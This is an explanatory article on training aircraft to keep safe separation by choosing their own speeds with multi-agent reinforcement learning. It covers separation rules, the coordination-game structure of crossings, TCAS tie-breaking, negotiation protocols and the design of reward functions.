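# Keeping aircraft apart when each chooses its own speed: multi-agent learning for separation

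## Separation in a shared sector, and speed as the only control

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, mostly by watching them on a radar display and radioing instructions to their pilots. Since 2019, researchers have tried a different arrangement for crowded airspace. Each aircraft stays on a fixed route and carries software that sets its speed, and the software learns from simulated traffic which speeds keep the aircraft apart. This technique is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. It is reinforcement learning because the software improves by trial and error, using a numerical score, and it is multi-agent because many aircraft choose their speeds at once. Having many agents makes the problem hard because a safe speed for one aircraft depends on the speeds the others pick.

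### Sectors, minima and near misses

The United States has 22 en-route centres, each covering a region of several states. To share the work among controllers, each centre divides its region into sectors by geography and altitude, as AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control* explains. *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the controllers' handbook from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, defines a sector as the airspace for which one team is responsible, whether the team is one person or three. The team's radar controller talks to the pilots, issues instructions, scans the display and hands each departing aircraft over to the next sector. Tower and approach controllers mostly put traffic in order for the runway, whereas, according to SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, en-route controllers mostly find and solve conflicts.

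The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft, and it varies with place and radar coverage. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets it at 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) for most en-route traffic, and 10 from flight level 600 (roughly 60,000 feet) upwards. Around airports it can fall to 3 miles for aircraft within 40 miles of the radar antenna. Controllers may also use 3 miles en route up to about 23,000 feet, but only in designated areas with good enough surveillance. Because of wake turbulence, a small aircraft may need 8 miles behind one of the largest airliners. The vertical minimum is typically 1,000 feet, according to the magazine Flying.

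Two aircraft need only one of these distances between them. An airliner may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher, so SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* defines a loss of separation as a breach of the horizontal and vertical minimums at the same time.

A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* uses the definition of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, under which two aircraft are in conflict when their projected paths would break a separation minimum. If someone acts in time, no loss of separation follows. A near mid-air collision is far worse than either. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* counts one when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or when a crew reports a collision hazard. SKYbrary's *NMAC* gives a tighter limit of 500 feet horizontally and 100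 feet vertically, taken from the technical standard for TCAS, the onboard system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. Five nautical miles is about 30,000 feet, some sixty times the 500-foot figure. Two aircraft can therefore lose separation and still pass miles apart, so a study that counts losses of separation is measuring how often aircraft breach the safety margin rather than how often they nearly collide.

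Research papers do not always use these terms in the same way. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) uses "conflict" for two aircraft already within 3 nautical miles of each other, which a controller would call a loss of separation. Its simulated airliners fly through en-route sectors, where the ordinary US minimum is 5 nautical miles, so the software's standard is easier to meet than a controller's usually is. Altitude plays no part because the software receives no altitude data.

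### A crossing in numbers

In a worked example from SKYbrary's article on conflict detection, two aircraft at the same level are on routes that cross. One is 100 nautical miles from the crossing and flies at 400 knots, so it gets there in 15 minutes. The other is 120 miles away and flies at 460 knots. It covers 115 miles in those 15 minutes, so it is still 5 miles from the crossing when the first aircraft passes through.

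That looks like exactly the minimum, but the gap is still closing. If the routes cross at right angles, the distance between the two aircraft, *t* hours after the slower one passes the crossing, is

√((400*t*)² + (5 − 460*t*)²)

and this is smallest about 22 seconds later, at 3.3 miles. The pair is in conflict and someone has to act.

Slowing the faster aircraft will resolve the conflict, and the size of the cut needed depends almost entirely on when it is made. In the right-angled crossing, if speed changes took effect at once, a cut of about 10 knots would be enough 15 minutes before the slower aircraft reached the crossing. With five minutes left it would take 28 knots, and with two minutes left, 62. Speed control builds up distance gradually. By the rules of thumb in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, a difference of 60 knots adds a mile every minute, and a difference of 6 knots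 adds a mile in ten minutes. An aircraft also takes a few minutes to settle at a new speed, so the 62-knot cut is not really available with only two minutes left.

### Why the routes stay fixed

SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes other choices for a controller facing that pair: move one aircraft to another level, turn it off its route (vectoring), send it on a direct shortcut, adjust its rate of climb or descent, or change its speed. Vectoring can solve nearly any conflict but usually lengthens the flight. Speed control takes longer to work and needs monitoring, because winds shift and crews may not comply exactly. But it disturbs the flight plan least, since the path and altitude stay the same.

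The learning studies use speed as the only control. In the simulations of Brittain and colleagues, an aircraft cannot leave its route, and every 12 seconds it selects one of three speed advisories (slow down, hold, or speed up) within the limits for its type. They chose this setup partly because they have dense low-altitude traffic in mind. They cite a 2019 study by Hunter and Wei, which argued that such traffic needs structured airspace, meaning fixed routes that cross and merge at known points.

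Fixed routes also simplify the problem. An aircraft's position can be described by its route and the distance it has left to fly, and at a single level conflicts can arise only along a route or where routes meet. This regularity also helps human controllers. SKYbrary describes how an experienced controller on a fixed network knows that an aircraft at one point and another at a second point will meet at a third. Routes that meet either cross or merge into one. Merging is more demanding because the aircraft must then stay apart along the whole shared stretch.

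Controlling only speed limits the software considerably, because it cannot turn an aircraft behind its neighbour or make it climb over the top. An airliner also cannot stop and wait at an intersection, as cars and some drones can, so Brittain and colleagues' aircraft have to start adjusting their speed well before they get there. A heavily loaded aircraft at high altitude may have a very narrow range of usable speeds. For short sectors, which traffic crosses in about ten minutes, SKYbrary recommends speed control for preserving an existing gap or adding a few miles to it. For converging traffic in complicated winds, it recommends a level change over speed control. The FAA's *Section 7. Speed Adjustment* also instructs controllers to avoid alternating decreases and increases, which the software can very easily produce when it makes a new choice every 12 seconds.

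Keeping aircraft apart by speed alone is therefore harder than the task a controller normally faces. When a speed-only system fails, it may be mainly because it could not order a turn or climb, rather than because the software learned poorly.

### Who makes the decision

Today a human controller decides for every aircraft in the sector, so the controller's attention limits how much traffic the sector can handle. Brittain and colleagues observe that the way tactical decisions are made en route has changed little in fifty years, and they want to raise a sector's capacity beyond what a person can keep track of.

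Computers on the ground could take over some of that load. Heinz Erzberger and his colleagues designed NASA's Autoresolver to assist controllers. According to Brittain and colleagues, it responds to each conflict by generating candidate flight paths one at a time and testing each against a list of conditions until one passes. They report that it has performed well in large simulations, but they want to avoid the computation needed to project flight paths forward repeatedly. A trained network can return an answer almost at once.

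Unlike the Autoresolver, which works with paths, time-based metering works with times. The system described in the FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)* uses wind forecasts, flight plans and the desired spacing to calculate when each aircraft should cross a chosen point, the meter fix, which produces an ordered queue. It can also suggest speeds that would help controllers deliver each aircraft on time. An aircraft's scheduled time changes with every radar update until the aircraft passes the "freeze horizon", when the time becomes fixed. According to the FAA glossary entry in 123ATC's *Freeze Horizon*, this gives the controller a steady target for planning delays.

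Brittain and colleagues object to freezing the schedule because an aircraft that cannot make its slot is a problem for a sequence that allows no deviation. The objection has some merit, but the real system is more flexible than they suggest. The FAA provides for rescheduling, also known as "rippling", in which staff can make the software recalculate frozen times. This lets the schedule recover, though a person may have to notice the problem and step in.

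Their alternative is to make the decision on board each aircraft, with no overall plan for the sector. Each aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position and its movement over a surveillance system called ADS-B, and its software chooses a speed using the reports from the others. If one aircraft slows unexpectedly, the others can respond at their next decision, at most 12 seconds later. Some earlier multi-agent schemes had aircraft negotiate by explicit procedures, whereas in Brittain and colleagues' approach the software learns how aircraft should yield to one another. It acts minutes before any danger of impact, well before collision avoidance systems such as TCAS step in.

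Drones and air taxis motivate much of this research. Planned low-altitude traffic is far denser than today's airline traffic. According to SKYbrary, conflicts among three or more aircraft are rare at present, and controllers can mostly treat them as several separate pairs. That probably won't work with large numbers of delivery drones, because moving one aircraft clear of a second may push it towards a third.

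Not all of these reasons specifically favour onboard decisions. Limited human attention is a reason to automate, but a central computer would also address it. A missed slot is a reason to revise plans quickly, which a central planner could do if it replanned often enough. The narrower case for deciding on board is that aircraft can respond quickly to local conditions, without a single planner whose task grows with every aircraft that enters. The drawback is that nobody has the whole plan, so any order in the traffic must result from the aircraft's separate choices.

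### Learning from simulated traffic

Reinforcement learning is easiest to follow with two aircraft. The ownship, the aircraft making the decision, is approaching a crossing, while an intruder on the other route holds its speed. Every 12 seconds, the ownship's software receives an observation, which consists of each aircraft's speed and distance to the crossing. It responds with an action, which is to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward 12 seconds and returns a single number, the reward. A simple reward would be −1 whenever the two aircraft are closer than the separation minimum, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, from the first aircraft entering to the last one leaving.

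The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and here it outputs a probability for each of the three actions. Early in training these probabilities are close to arbitrary, and the ownship handles the crossing badly. After each batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than average more likely and the others less likely. The ownship learns to slow down early, without a programmer specifying it, because episodes in which it does so score better.

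Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. In the notation of Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, the sum has the form

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal when speed is the only control. Fifteen minutes is 75 decisions at 12-second intervals. With γ at 0.99, the value Brittain and colleagues use, a penalty 75 decisions away still counts for 47% of its full size. With γ at 0.9 it would count for less than a thousandth, and training would have almost no reason to favour the cheap 10-knot correction over waiting until the crossing is close.

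This process could not be run with real aircraft, because a policy in training makes mistakes by design and Brittain and colleagues trained each of their systems for 100,000 episodes. Most of the research on speed-based separation uses BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. BlueSky can run faster than real time, and because it is built around the programming language Python, a learning program can easily read every aircraft's state. It also models the performance of different aircraft types, so a simulated Airbus A320 has an A320's range of cruise speeds. Its developers did not build it for reinforcement learning, so Brittain and colleagues had to write an extension that runs many copies in parallel. Razzaghi and colleagues warn that no simulator copies reality perfectly, and they list this gap among the field's unsolved problems.

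Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, used the BlueSky simulator to begin the deep-learning work on many aircraft that each choose their own speed.

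## Why separate speed choices make a coordination game

When one aircraft is slightly behind another on the way to a crossing, it is natural to slow the later one. If both would arrive at the same time, somebody has to decide which goes first. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are flying at the same level on perpendicular routes, each 40 nautical miles from the crossing and moving at 450 knots. If nobody acts, they will collide there in 5 minutes and 20 seconds.

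This example is an original calculation that assumes still air and instant speed changes. The separation minimum is 3 nautical miles, as in Brittain and colleagues' simulations. Each aircraft's software can slow to 420 knots, hold 450 or speed up to 480.

### How far apart the aircraft pass

Call the starting distance D and the two speeds vA and vB. After t hours, A is D − vA·t from the crossing and B is D − vB·t. Because the routes meet at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between the aircraft:

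√((D − vA·t)² + (D − vB·t)²)

Setting the derivative of the part under the root to zero shows that the distance is smallest when t = D(vA + vB) / (vA² + vB²). Putting that time back into the expression gives the closest approach:

D × |vA − vB| / √(vA² + vB²)

The numerator depends on the difference between the speeds. If A speeds up to 480 knots and B slows to 420, they pass 40 × 60 / 638 = 3.8 miles apart. If only one of them changes speed, they pass 1.8 or 1.9 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. If both slow down or both speed up, the difference is zero and they still collide, 23 seconds later than before if they slow down and 20 seconds earlier if they speed up.

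A payoff table lists the score for each combination of choices. Here, both aircraft score 1 if they stay at least 3 miles apart and 0 if they do not.

| | B slows to 420 | B holds 450 | B speeds up to 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slows to 420 | 0 (collision) | 0 (1.9 miles) | 1 (3.8 miles) |
| A holds 450 | 0 (1.9 miles) | 0 (collision) | 0 (1.8 miles) |
| A speeds up to 480 | 1 (3.8 miles) | 0 (1.8 miles) | 0 (collision) |

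Only two squares are safe. A goes first in one and B goes first in the other, and they are mirror images, so nothing in the geometry favours either. A's software also can't work out the right speed from A's own situation, because slowing down is correct if B speeds up but leads to a collision if B slows down too.

Both aircraft have to act here because of the 30-knot limit. If A could slow by 46 knots, that would be enough to keep them 3 miles apart. But B's right choice would still depend on whether A slowed down, because the aircraft would still collide if both slowed by 46 knots. A 5-mile minimum, the usual one for en-route traffic in the United States, would require a speed difference of about 80 knots.

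Game theorists call this a coordination game because everyone gains by settling on the same plan, and more than one plan would work. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both "A first, B second" and "B first, A second" are equilibria, because the aircraft lose separation if only one of them changes its choice.

The table also contains a bad equilibrium, in which both aircraft hold 450 knots and collide. Neither can improve its score alone, because if only one changes speed, they still pass less than 3 miles apart. If the score rose gradually with distance, this equilibrium would disappear, because passing at 1.8 miles would score higher than colliding.

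Choosing at random would not reliably separate the two aircraft. If each one's software is equally likely to slow down or speed up, they make the same choice half the time. They can try again if the software chooses every 12 seconds, but opposite 30-knot changes produce 3 miles of separation only if they begin at least 32 miles from the crossing. The aircraft cover the 8 miles before that point in about a minute, which leaves time for six choices. In one encounter out of 64, they will make the same choice all six times. Even that failure rate assumes that both aircraft stick to their choices as soon as they differ, which is a rule they would have to share.

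### When each operator would rather go first

So far A and B have had identical interests. In practice, slowing down costs time, and time costs operators money. Suppose that a loss of separation scores −100, slowing down scores −1, and speeding up costs nothing (which ignores the extra fuel). Leaving out the option to hold speed, the table becomes this, with A's score first in each square:

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
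|---|---|---|
| A slows down | −101, −101 | −1, 0 |
| A speeds up | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

The two safe outcomes are still equilibria, and both operators still care far more about separation than about delay, but each operator now prefers a different safe outcome. This is much like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In both games, a player can benefit from refusing to yield. If B is certain to speed up, A's best choice is to slow down and accept −1. But if both operators insist on speeding up, the aircraft collide.

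The crossing differs from chicken in one respect that matters for safety. Two drivers who both swerve avoid a crash, but two aircraft that both slow down by the same amount still collide, so "when in doubt, slow down" is not a safe policy for everyone to follow. In this respect the crossing is closer to the "battle of the sexes", a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

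The game also has an equilibrium in which both aircraft choose at random. If each slows down with a probability of 49.5%, neither operator can gain by changing its own odds, because slowing down and speeding up both have an expected score of −50.5. The aircraft then lose separation half the time. Even an operator whose aircraft always went second would do much better, with a score of −1. Going first gains an operator far less than failing to agree loses, so both should accept even an arbitrary rule for who goes first.

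### The aircraft behind

Suppose A gives way and slows to 420 knots. A follower, F, is 5 miles behind A on the same route, still flying at 450 knots. F gains half a mile every minute, so after four minutes it is only 3 miles behind. A takes 5 minutes and 43 seconds to reach the crossing, so F has to slow down before A gets there.

A fourth aircraft, C, is on B's route, 50 miles from the crossing and also flying at 450 knots. At the start, only A and B were in conflict, and F and C would have passed 3.5 miles apart. If F slows to 420 knots immediately, it will pass 1.2 miles from C. If F waits to slow down until it is exactly 3 miles behind A, it will pass 2.7 miles from C, which is still too close.

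Either way, resolving the first conflict has created another, between two aircraft that were not in conflict before. If F slows immediately, C can resolve the new conflict by also slowing to 420 knots, as long as no aircraft is close behind it, but three aircraft will then have slowed to keep the original two apart. Sending A first would not have avoided a second conflict, because B would then be the slower of the pair and would pass 1.5 miles from F.

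A busy sector is harder than a collection of separate pairs because the pairs share aircraft. F's speed has to suit both A and C, and C's has to suit both F and the aircraft behind C. If each aircraft chooses once from three speeds, the payoff table has 81 entries for four aircraft and 59,049 for ten. Later speed changes add more combinations.

### A schedule or a priority rule

The most direct solution is to take the choice away from the aircraft. A central scheduler could give B a crossing time of 5 minutes and A a time of 5 minutes 43 seconds, then fit F and C in behind them. This is no longer a game, because one party chooses the outcome. Time-based metering works in roughly this way. However, the scheduler needs current information about every aircraft and a working link to each one.

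A priority rule leaves the decisions on board but makes them predictable. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, uses one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the last layer of protection, most active in the final minute before a collision. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend, partly because airliners can usually manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally. The software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest approach. It then looks for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance.

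Two aircraft that both climb have the same problem as two that both slow down. Usually one TCAS unit detects the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other unit takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both decide at the same moment and choose the same direction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, explains that the aircraft with the higher 24-bit transponder address then reverses its advisory, so its pilots might hear "climb" followed by "descend, descend NOW".

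The address has nothing to do with which aircraft could more easily change direction. It works as a tie-breaker because each aircraft has a different one and both computers apply the same rule. The ranking also limits later reversals. If an advisory is failing because of how the other aircraft is moving, the lower-address aircraft may reverse it once in the encounter, and the higher-address aircraft must then reverse too. The higher-address aircraft generally cannot start such a reversal itself. (In ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, it can do so if the other aircraft has not yet issued an advisory.)

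Such a rigid rule can cause trouble when someone doesn't comply. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reports that European analysts found a safety weakness in the limits on TCAS's ability to reverse an advisory. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, the software now bypasses the address rule in one dangerous situation, a "vertical chase" in which the aircraft would pass with very little height between them. EUROCONTROL also warns that a pilot who ignores an advisory restricts what the other aircraft's system can do. The other aircraft may then have less protection than if the first had carried no TCAS.

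TCAS has nevertheless done well in service. Katz and colleagues report that the rate of mid-air collisions among jet transports fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, while flying hours rose eightfold. They add that TCAS is widely considered an important contributor. Radar, training and procedures also improved over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to TCAS, let alone to its tie-break.

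The same method applied to speed would settle the dispute between A and B at 40 miles. But the late timing of TCAS is a poor fit for speed changes. Katz and colleagues cite studies of quadrotors and air taxis in which speed advisories brought little benefit so close to a collision, though they may be more useful further ahead. A rule for pairs also doesn't cover F and C. TCAS can handle several threats at once, but EUROCONTROL puts such encounters at less than 1% of TCAS advisories, so most experience with TCAS comes from pairs.

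### Giving one trajectory priority

*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) gives priority to one aircraft's whole trajectory and makes the surrounding traffic fit around it. The test case is a light aircraft that has lost its engine and must glide to a landing site. It has little freedom to manoeuvre, so the others have good reason to give way. The system plans the glide, compares it with the intended paths of nearby aircraft and sends an advisory to each aircraft whose path conflicts with the glide.

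An aircraft still on the ground waits there. For one in the air, the system first looks for a suitable speed change. If it finds none within its time limit, it tries a change of altitude, then a longer path, then a diversion to a holding point. Before issuing any advisory, it checks that the new path does not increase that aircraft's total or peak risk with the rest of the traffic. F would need a check like this before slowing down behind A. The check allows the other aircraft to be less than fully separated, since some missions involve flying close together on purpose.

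Tekaslan and colleagues simulated more than 900 forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The system found a workable advisory for all 575 conflicts, and planning, messages and advisories together never took more than 5.7 seconds. Speed changes were the most common solution, at 36.2%, followed by waiting on the ground at 27.3% and diversion at 17.9%. Speed advisories took effect an average of 380 seconds before the predicted conflict, compared with 119 seconds for altitude changes, which fits the slowness of speed control. The shortest lead time was 138 seconds for a speed advisory and under 8 seconds for an altitude change.

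These are strong results for a planner, but they come mostly from calculated paths. The team used detailed flight simulations only to check that representative aircraft could follow the advisories. The system also depends on every aircraft sharing its intended path and receiving instructions over a datalink. Tekaslan and colleagues have not yet measured the delay to other traffic, which could be considerable because the diversions averaged 23 miles of flying.

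Absolute priority has another drawback. If A receives it in the invented crossing, A stays at 450 knots and B must make the whole adjustment. Tekaslan and colleagues limit airliners to speed changes of 30 knots, and if B slows by that much 40 miles from the crossing, it produces only 1.9 miles of separation. It would have to start slowing about 62 miles out to produce 3 miles. At 40 miles, B would therefore need a new altitude or a longer path, although speed changes alone would have been enough if both aircraft had made them.

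There also has to be a way to decide which aircraft gets priority. That is easy when one has an engine failure, but A and B have equally ordinary reasons to be on time. If both could declare priority, they would be in a game of chicken over declaring it. Tekaslan and colleagues leave open how to rank several emergencies at once.

### Bargaining over who goes first

Negotiation can reflect how much a delay would cost each operator, unlike a transponder address or a declared priority. Wangermann and Stengel (1996), in *Distributed optimization and principled negotiation for advanced air traffic management*, modelled the airspace as a game and proposed negotiation to let users pursue their own preferences while staying coordinated. In a later version of their scheme, a central controller checked that the proposed trajectories did not clash.

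In *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management Using Cooperative Multiagent Negotiation*, Wollkind, Valasek and Ioerger (2004) had aircraft negotiate directly with each other. Each aircraft's computer generates six options: turn left, turn right, climb, descend, fly 50 knots faster or fly 50 knots slower. Pairing one aircraft's options with the other's gives 36 possible deals. The computers discard every deal that would still bring the aircraft within 3 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. They also exchange each option's utility, which is how much it saves compared with a fallback plan.

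The bargaining then runs in rounds. Each computer opens with the deal that suits its own aircraft best. If neither accepts the other's offer, each works out a number called its risk:

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of own offer − utility of the fallback)

All three utilities are the aircraft's own. A high risk means that the aircraft would lose nearly as much utility by conceding as by failing to reach an agreement. The aircraft with the lower risk concedes just enough to make the other concede next.

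Suppose A and B can agree only on "A first" or "B first", and that if they fail to agree, each takes a detour with a penalty of 5. Going second carries a penalty of 1 for A and 2 for B. Compared with the detour, going first is then worth 5 to either aircraft, while going second is worth 4 to A and 3 to B. A's risk is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 and B's is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, so A concedes and B goes first, which also gives the lower total penalty. If going second carried a penalty of 1 for both, their risks would be equal and the formula would not determine who should concede. They would still need something like a coin toss to break the tie, but both could now see the same result.

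Wollkind and colleagues stress that this way of bargaining is an equilibrium, meaning that if one aircraft follows it, the other can do no better than to follow it too. The example above suggests that an aircraft could still gain by misreporting its utilities, although they say, citing earlier work on the protocol, that it cannot. If A claimed that going second cost it 3, its risk would appear to be 0.6, and B would give way. The equilibrium does not rule this out, because it concerns the choice of bargaining strategy and not the honesty of the reported costs. A system shared by competing operators would need a way to verify those costs.

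A more basic difficulty is what happens if negotiation fails. In most uses of this protocol, everyone then carries on as before, but two aircraft in conflict must not do that. Wollkind and colleagues therefore had to supply a safe fallback before any bargaining began, and they used an older method that finds a course that is safe whatever the other aircraft does. This fallback provides the safety, and negotiation makes a safe solution more efficient.

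In tests of several hundred random encounters between two aircraft, each with 10 to 20 minutes' warning, the negotiated plans avoided the conflict every time. In 100 trials where cost meant distance flown, negotiation cut the two aircraft's costs by 6.1% and 9.3% compared with the fallback. In another 100, one aircraft's cost also included turns and altitude changes, and its saving rose to 27.8%. The paper reports a saving of 8.5% for the other aircraft, but the average costs printed beside that figure differ by less than 1%.

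The savings are measured against a deliberately cautious plan, so they do not show that negotiation would beat a competent controller. No trial included more than two aircraft. With six options each, three aircraft have 216 possible deals and ten have more than 60 million, so a larger negotiation would need a way to avoid examining them all. It would also need a reliable link, and every operator would have to install the same protocol.

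### A convention learned by practice

The remaining option is to let the software learn how to give way, as Brittain and colleagues do. A simplified version of the A and B example shows how training can produce a convention. Suppose the software can only slow down or speed up, and early in training B happens to speed up 55% of the time. A is then safe in 55% of encounters when it slows down and in 45% when it speeds up. Training therefore makes A more likely to slow down, which makes speeding up even safer for B. The imbalance grows until B almost always goes first.

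B ended up going first only because of how often it sped up at the start. Had it started by speeding up 45% of the time, A would have ended up going first. The software also needs a way to distinguish the two roles, such as the route each aircraft is on. If both aircraft used identical copies of one network and had mirror-image observations, they would need some other difference, or some randomness, to make opposite choices.

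With a learned convention, the aircraft need not exchange offers or wait for a central plan. Training can also include followers and several crossings at once, for which nobody has a simple rule. Much of the work is done before the aircraft fly, in the many simulated episodes that training requires. But nobody writes the convention down, so an engineer cannot read it like the TCAS address rule. Tekaslan and colleagues also object that learned methods would need training on a broad range of encounters, vehicle types and operating limits, and would be difficult to certify.

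The convention also works only between aircraft that share it. One operator's software might learn to send eastbound traffic first, and another's to send northbound traffic first. Each would keep its own aircraft apart, but an eastbound aircraft from the first operator could still collide with a northbound one from the second.

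## Rewards that make it worthwhile to give way

Training can teach aircraft to give way only if doing so earns them a better score than not doing so. A designer controls this through the reward function, the formula that scores each aircraft after every action.

Brittain and Wei used a short reward function in 2019. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft receives a reward that depends only on *d*, its distance from the nearest other aircraft.

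| Distance *d* in nautical miles | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 | −1 |
| From 3 to just under 10 | −α + β*d* |
| 10 or more | 0 |

They set α to 0.1 and β to 0.005. The reward is therefore −0.1 + 0.015 = −0.085 at 3 miles, −0.07 at 6 miles, and −0.05 just under 10 miles. It jumps to 0 at 10 miles.

The −1 penalizes a loss of separation, which is the outcome to avoid. The middle band helps with learning, because a close pass scores slightly worse than a wider one even when both are legal. The penalty grows slowly within that band, though. Closing from just under 10 miles to 3 lowers the reward by a further 0.035, less than the 0.05 an aircraft loses by coming inside 10 miles at all.

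The formula gives the same penalty at every distance below 3 miles, so a collision carries no larger penalty per step than passing 2.9 miles apart. It still removes the bad equilibrium in the earlier example, where A and B both hold 450 knots and collide. If only one of them changes speed, they still lose separation, but for about 26 seconds instead of 34, which reduces each one's penalty by a little over half a point on average.

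Small penalties also add up. An aircraft that follows 6 miles behind another is penalized 0.07 at every step, and in just under three minutes the total equals the penalty for one step of breach. In principle, a policy could score better by accepting a brief breach that ended a long period of close following. Brittain and Wei's trained aircraft almost never lost separation, so this doesn't seem to have mattered in their sectors.

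### Both aircraft pay for a breach

Brittain and Wei describe their reward as identical for all aircraft but "locally applied", meaning that each aircraft's reward depends on the distance to its own nearest neighbour. If aircraft A and B come within 3 miles of each other, both receive −1, while an aircraft 20 miles from any other still receives 0.

If only the second aircraft to reach the crossing were penalized for a breach, the first would have no reason to adjust its speed, although A and B can stay 3 miles apart only if both act. The local reward penalizes both, so each has a reason to act. The 2019 formula also does not penalize speed changes, so neither aircraft has a reason to prefer going first, and the crossing is a pure coordination game rather than a game of chicken.

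The local reward fails when the aircraft that could help is not one of the two in trouble. In the earlier four-aircraft example, A slows to 420 knots to let B go first at 480. F follows A and C follows B, both at 450. After 3 minutes and 48 seconds, F has closed to 3.1 miles behind A. If A stays at 420 knots, F must also slow down and will then pass 2.6 miles from C. Suppose C cannot slow down because other aircraft are close behind it.

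A could prevent this breach by returning to 450 knots at that moment. F would then not need to slow down, and it would pass 3.5 miles from C. A would pass 3.2 miles from B instead of 3.8, which is still legal. But A's nearest neighbour is F, 3.1 miles behind, whichever speed A chooses, so A receives −0.0845 per step in both cases. By speeding up, A would gain only a slightly earlier exit from the sector. F and C each lose about 0.9 points for every step of their breach, but A's reward includes none of that loss. Although all the aircraft share one network, each choice is still evaluated in training by the reward of the aircraft that made it.

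### Putting a price on speed changes

Without a penalty for changing speed, a policy can switch back and forth between fast and slow without losing reward. In 2020, Brittain and colleagues therefore added a penalty of ψ = 0.001 each time an aircraft slows down or speeds up, so that aircraft would change speed only to prevent a loss of separation.

They also wanted ψ to be much smaller than α, so that avoiding the penalty would never be worth a breach. An aircraft that changed speed at all 75 decisions in a 15-minute flight would lose 0.075 points, as much as it would lose in a single step 5 miles from another aircraft under the 2019 settings. The penalty makes the third-aircraft problem slightly worse, because A would now lose 0.001 points by changing speed to help F and C.

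The 2020 paper's table of settings gives the slope of the middle band as 0.05, ten times the 2019 value. This is probably a misprint for 0.005, because Brittain and colleagues write that this part of the formula should penalise aircraft as they approach the separation minimum. With a slope of 0.05, the reward would be +0.05 at 3 miles, +0.2 at 6 and almost +0.4 just under 10, compared with 0 beyond 10. Aircraft would score best by staying just inside 10 miles of each other, and three steps there would more than offset the penalty for one step of breach. If Brittain and colleagues did train with 0.05, their aircraft had an unintended incentive to bunch together. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find out which value they used.

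Other designers have penalised speed changes differently. The slides for *Air Traffic Control using Multi-agent RL* (2021) include penalties for lateness, congestion and fuel, with the fuel penalty depending on how far an aircraft's speed is from its original speed. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a reward that discourages many small corrections. The resulting policy tends to issue instructions in clusters, when an aircraft needs a larger manoeuvre.

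### When aircraft can stop in mid-air

Unlike airliners, many drones and air taxis can hover. Under the 2019 formula, an aircraft hovering 10 miles from everyone else would score 0 at every step, the highest score available. Two aircraft could also block each other indefinitely, each waiting for the other to go. A reward for aircraft that can hover therefore has to encourage them to reach their destinations as well as to give way.

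In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) reward aircraft for making progress. Their separation minimum is 5 nautical miles, and aircraft can fly at any speed from zero to their maximum. An aircraft with no conflict ahead earns a positive reward, which is highest at its desired speed. When the simulator predicts a loss of separation within a fixed period, the aircraft receives a penalty that grows as the predicted loss gets closer in time. Once separation is lost, a further penalty grows as the distance shrinks. An aircraft that comes within 500 feet of another loses 100 points, so the formula distinguishes a near mid-air collision from a less serious loss of separation.

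Penalizing a breach as soon as the simulator predicts it also gives the aircraft a reason to act early. Aziz and Wei's aircraft make a decision every second, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the penalty came only with the breach, five minutes later, it would count for just 5% of its full size.

The speed reward alone doesn't rule out deadlock, so Aziz and Wei's simulator removes any aircraft more than 20 minutes late, a limit they chose with battery life in mind. They suspect that a reward given every second can lead agents to neglect rarer penalties. Their larger networks did worse than the smallest one, and they suggest that the larger ones may have optimized too much for speed or, more simply, needed more training.

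In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used more reward terms for simulated delivery drones, which make a decision every three seconds.

| Situation | Reward | Behaviour it discourages or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 metres of another drone | −1, and both drones leave the simulation | Discourages near mid-air collisions |
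| Between 100 and 500 metres | From −0.1 up to 0 | Discourages crowding |
| Slower than about 5 metres per second | −0.001 | Discourages getting stuck |
| Close to top speed | −0.0001 | Discourages wasting energy |
| Slowing down or speeding up | −0.0001 | Discourages needless changes |
| Choosing a different action from last time | −0.00001 | Discourages jerky flight |
| Every step before the time limit | −0.0001 | Discourages delay |
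| Reaching the destination | +0.1 | Encourages finishing the delivery |
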